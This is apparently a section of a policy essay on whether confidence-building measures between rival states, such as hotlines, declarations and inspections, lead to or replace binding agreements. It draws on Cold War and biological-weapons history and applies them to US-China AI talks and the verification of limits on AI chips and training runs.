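Narrow measures that tell particular officers or officials what to do have worked better than broad transparency. The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs), the American and Soviet navies' rules for encounters, notices of missile launches and the cyber contact networks all kept working when relations were bad. Broad transparency has held up less well when relations collapsed. Russia, for example, stopped explaining its troop movements before invading Ukraine. India and Pakistan's exchange of lists of nuclear facilities is an exception, perhaps because both sides provide the same information on a fixed date and neither has to allow inspections.

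However, a measure's survival is weak evidence that it helps. States keep some measures partly because they demand little, and a rarely used hotline will outlast an inspection scheme that regularly irritates generals. The comparison is also unfair to transparency, which is meant to change beliefs slowly, while a contact can prove useful in an afternoon. The Tübingen scale rates verified limits and joint defence planning far above a single exchange of information. That ranking may well be right for states that can agree on such measures, but tense rivals usually can't.

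For rival states developing advanced AI, the evidence supports starting with rules that do not depend on goodwill, such as a requirement to acknowledge a message within an hour. The two sides should expect these rules to limit accidents rather than hostility. If the results of the Kertzer experiments apply here, a reassuring gesture will mostly persuade people in the other government who were not very worried already. A rule can help even if the most suspicious officials there never change their minds, as long as they let the duty officer follow it.

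States developing advanced AI could also collect better evidence of whether these measures work than earlier rivals did. Washington and Beijing could start counting AI incidents before their new channel opens and continue afterwards with the same definition. For comparison, they could also keep counting kinds of incident that the channel does not cover. Each government could have its duty officers write down their assessment of an incident both before and after reading the other side's notice. A few dozen such records would show whether the notices changed the officers' assessments, though probably neither government would publish them.

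## Stepping stone to binding agreements or substitute for them

Even if confidence-building measures do little to reduce tension, they may help rivals reach a binding agreement, meaning a legal commitment that limits what each may build or do. They may also give a government an excuse to avoid one. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988, for example, helped the United States and the Soviet Union bring a limit on the size of nuclear tests into force, but some Pentagon officials reportedly liked it because it delayed a complete ban.

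### How a measure can prepare a treaty

A treaty that cuts forces has to start from numbers both sides accept. Talks on troop cuts in central Europe began in 1973 and went on for more than 15 years without result, partly because the Warsaw Pact declared roughly 150,000 fewer ground troops than NATO counted. Regular declarations reveal such disagreements before any limit depends on the numbers. For AI, states would have to agree on the size of each country's stock of chips.

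Voluntary measures also let governments try out procedures. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, went to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspections of its military exercises. American officers carried out the first one near Minsk a year later, while negotiators in Geneva worked out much more intrusive inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then Soviet generals had some experience of what foreign inspectors do and learn.

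Officials who run a channel for years learn which of their foreign counterparts can answer technical questions. A measure can also create supporters at home, such as an agency with a budget for inspections or scientists who can tell legislators that checking works. The US Senate left the 1974 treaty on nuclear test limits unratified for 16 years, then approved it by 98 votes to 0 in 1990, after the joint experiment and new rules for measuring explosions.

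### How a measure can take a treaty's place

After a frightening accident, a government can sign a hotline agreement within weeks and cite it as evidence that it has acted. The hotline may be useful, but the public may lose interest before anyone negotiates binding limits. Officials can also say every year that limits must wait for more trust, because nobody has defined how much trust is enough.

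A government can also use a treaty proposal as an excuse to refuse smaller steps, by offering a ban it knows its rival will reject and then citing the rejection.

Confidence-building measures could make a binding agreement more likely by improving verification, or less likely by weakening political will. Suppose a binding AI agreement within five years requires a reliable way to check compliance, which has a 20% chance of being ready, and enough political will, which has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of an agreement is 10%. A programme of declarations and joint tests might raise the chance of reliable verification to 60% but, by calming the public, lower the chance of enough political will to 30%. The chance of an agreement would then rise to 18%. If the chance of enough political will fell to 10% instead, the chance of an agreement would drop to 6%.

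A hotline gives governments almost no practice in counting and checking, so if it relieves the pressure for a treaty, it makes one less likely. A hotline may still be worth having because it could prevent a war in the meantime. But governments that want a treaty later also need measures that give them this practice.

### Which measures led to treaties

| Measure | Binding agreement | What the measure contributed | What else mattered |
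|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987 | Soviet acceptance of foreign inspectors | Missile talks had begun in 1981; Gorbachev wanted a deal |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, signed in 1990 | Practice in inspecting and reporting | Earlier talks on troop cuts; large Soviet cuts announced in 1988 |
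| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Test-limit treaty of 1974, in force from 1990 | A trial of both sides' measuring methods | The two sides had agreed on the limit 14 years earlier |
| Biological declarations, from 1987 | None; talks on a protocol collapsed in 2001 | Incomplete lists of laboratories and programmes | Negotiators had a mandate and a draft, but Washington rejected it |
| Missile code of 2002 and space recommendations of 2013 | None | Notices of launches and proposals for warnings in orbit | States never agreed on what to limit |

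The biological weapons protocol came closer to adoption than the other failed agreements. In 1991 members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts to study possible ways of verifying compliance. They examined 21, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages that would have made declarations compulsory and provided for visits, investigations and a permanent organisation.

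The United States rejected the draft that July. Its negotiator said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. In December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. When they resumed it, they agreed on a programme of annual meetings.

The declarations did not cause this failure, but they did little to prevent it, because too few members filed them during the talks to give negotiators a good baseline. With the protocol abandoned, the voluntary forms were the main regular exchange of information left after 2001, and so they became a substitute for it.

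For space and missiles, governments disagreed about what a treaty should cover. Russia and China proposed a ban on weapons in orbit in 2008. The United States objected that nobody could verify it and that it left out anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, such as the one China had tested the year before. The European Union offered a voluntary code of conduct instead, but talks on it broke down in 2015. No worldwide treaty limiting missiles followed the 2002 code either.

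In each successful case, governments were already negotiating limits or had agreed on one before they adopted the confidence-building measure. The measure helped with a specific obstacle, usually how to verify compliance. The biological case shows that negotiations and a draft agreement are not enough if a leading power decides that inspections would harm it more than help it.

All three successes date from 1986 to 1990 and depended on the same Soviet leader, so they may be closer to one case than three. Argentina and Brazil provide a separate example, though there too a political change had come first. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987, and in 1991 the two countries signed an agreement on mutual inspections.

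Confidence-building measures sometimes outlast the treaties that follow them. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2023, but most European states still exchange notices under the Vienna Document.

AI currently looks more like biology or space than like missiles in 1986, because it has many civilian uses and the two leading powers have not agreed on anything to limit. But chips are easier to count than germs, so confidence-building measures could help verify compliance with a binding agreement if the politics changed.

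### Should AI talks aim for a treaty?

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander say the US-China dialogue should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They worry that Washington might offer chips in return for Chinese restraint. Any worldwide forum that grows out of the talks should, they say, stay strictly non-regulatory. They would postpone red lines until some trust has returned, but they don't explain how to tell when it has.

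Sheehan also rejects bargaining, because he doubts that a government would work seriously on safety merely as a concession to a rival. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and would treat any as a bonus. He argues that the most important decisions will be those each government makes at home. He admits that this approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

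The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to cover verification now, because adapting quickly would be hard without preparation. Its 2026 report on AI systems that carry out AI research recommends that American and Chinese officials discuss which checking technologies they would use, and whether the two governments or a third party should do the auditing. It also recommends that the United States build a data centre at home that is designed to be fully verifiable, and pay outsiders to look for ways to cheat. These steps are meant to make limits possible if both countries later want them, without committing either country to limits.

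The same report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with action against distillation and the theft of model weights. It estimates that the American lead is about eight months and that policy measures together might, at best, extend it to more than two years, while chip and equipment controls alone would add only several months. It argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time and leverage. But Chinese officials could reasonably see these measures, alongside the proposed verification talks, as a plan to hold China back first and then freeze the gap. An American government with a two-year lead might also see less need for an agreement.

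The Center for American Progress did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty, but wanted the two governments to use them to begin discussing how to slow frontier development. It argued that this requires only that both understand the danger of losing control of AI, since each would then have its own reasons to act.

### The staged plan of 2025

Scher and colleagues have the most ambitious aim, a verified ban on large training runs. They argue that restraint by one country would achieve little, because an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Since neither side would trust the other to stop, both would have to monitor how AI chips are used. The paper concedes that the political will for this does not exist, and describes one path by which governments might get there:

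1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The governments begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give each other notice of large training runs and deployments.
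3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They put a formal agreement into force.

Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The paper calls the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation and gives no dates for the stages.

The sequence puts research on verification in the first stage, before the hotline. The United States and China have so far agreed on an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, but have not made the promise on cyberattacks or announced any joint work on verification.

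The third stage is also a much larger step than the second. A government that has given notice of its training runs for two years has not shown that it would cancel a run or let foreign inspectors watch its chips. European governments took a similar step in the late 1980s, but only after Soviet policy had changed.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government opposes global rules for AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes the president telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of the technology. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist regulation" instead. Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict limits of any kind, but opposing "globalist" regulation could leave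 room for a deal between two governments.

Treasury Secretary Bessent has ruled out a pause for a different reason. According to the Center for American Progress, he said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That objection would be weaker if China agreed to pause and the United States could check that it had. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that two months later Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That description presents the dialogue as confidence-building and does not mention limits.

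China's stated position is more favorable to rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, and in Shenzhen urged the United States and China to coordinate on preventing AI risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

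A Chinese state television post before the September talks set out two conditions, which the Center for American Progress says many observers took to be Beijing's own. It said that China and the United States should first separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington should prove that any rules bind American companies, including through third-party audits. The Center thinks the United States has already met much of the second condition or soon will, partly because an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028.

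China risks little by calling for rules while the United States refuses them. It did not endorse even the nonbinding military AI documents from Seoul and A Coruña. An American offer to negotiate a specific limit would test China's position much better than another speech, but the United States has made no such offer.

### The argument from speed

Fifteen years passed between the Helsinki Final Act and the treaty on conventional forces. AI may leave governments much less time. IFP notes that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and that METR, in a simple forecast, projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If AI research speeds up as a result, a gradual process of building trust through notices and visits might still be in its early stages when the most dangerous systems arrive.

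Barnett, who also worked on the 2025 plan, examines what governments could lose by waiting. The paper lists 15 developments that could make later limits harder or impossible, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Refusing international verification is reversible, since a government can change its mind. The paper rates better training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

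Confidence-building measures mostly address reversible problems, while irreversible ones continue, such as the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates that Barnett cites suggest that this amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A developer could train an equally capable model within that limit after about four years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate.

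The European record is somewhat encouraging, because progress was slow for political reasons during most of the fifteen years. Once Soviet policy had changed, the missile treaty followed the Stockholm Document by less than 15 months. The same interval starting in December 2026 would end in March 2028, the date of OpenAI's target. But American and Chinese officials have no AI equivalent of the years of proposals that the missile negotiators could draw on.

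The argument from speed is therefore strongest against waiting to build trust before developing verification technology. Two governments can set up a hotline in weeks, but they may need years to develop a device that checks what a chip is doing and to convince each other that it works. Waiting for the hotline to build trust before starting on the device would waste most of the available time. Governments can begin the technical work without deciding on a treaty, and it would also help them check voluntary declarations.

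IFP would prefer that other governments help develop verification tools, or at least observe the work, but it considers starting quickly more important than foreign support. If the United States builds a device without China, Chinese officials may distrust it, and the two countries would then have to spend time testing it together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the American cable in 1988. Inviting Chinese engineers to join at the design stage could slow the work at first but save time overall.

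### Signs to watch for

A confidence-building measure is more likely to be a step toward a binding agreement if governments have agreed on what comes next. The 1983 mandate for the Stockholm talks described confidence-building as a first stage, with disarmament to follow. The September 2026 statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, promise an exchange of views but name no later stage.

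The content of the exchanges can also suggest whether they are leading to a binding agreement. If the two countries begin counting chips in the same units and answering questions about gaps in the totals, they are producing figures that a binding limit could use, which repeating general statements about human control does not do. Forms that stay the same for years while the technology changes, as the biological ones have since 2011, suggest that governments have settled for the appearance of openness.

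Spending is a more reliable sign than a communiqué that a government is working toward a binding agreement, because it is harder to fake. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing agency. Outsiders could see whether Congress provides the money, how much goes to verification, and whether China pays for similar work. A trial in which engineers from both countries try to fool the same monitoring device would be stronger evidence than spending.

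Domestic law also matters, because a government cannot promise to limit training runs it has no power to stop. New powers to inspect data centres or halt a run would make a binding promise possible, even if the government adopted them for its own reasons.

The response to the next serious AI accident may be the clearest test of whether the channel helps prepare a binding agreement or replaces one. Officials could use what they learn from the accident to propose a threshold, an inspection or a limit, or they could cite the channel's existence as proof that they need do nothing more.
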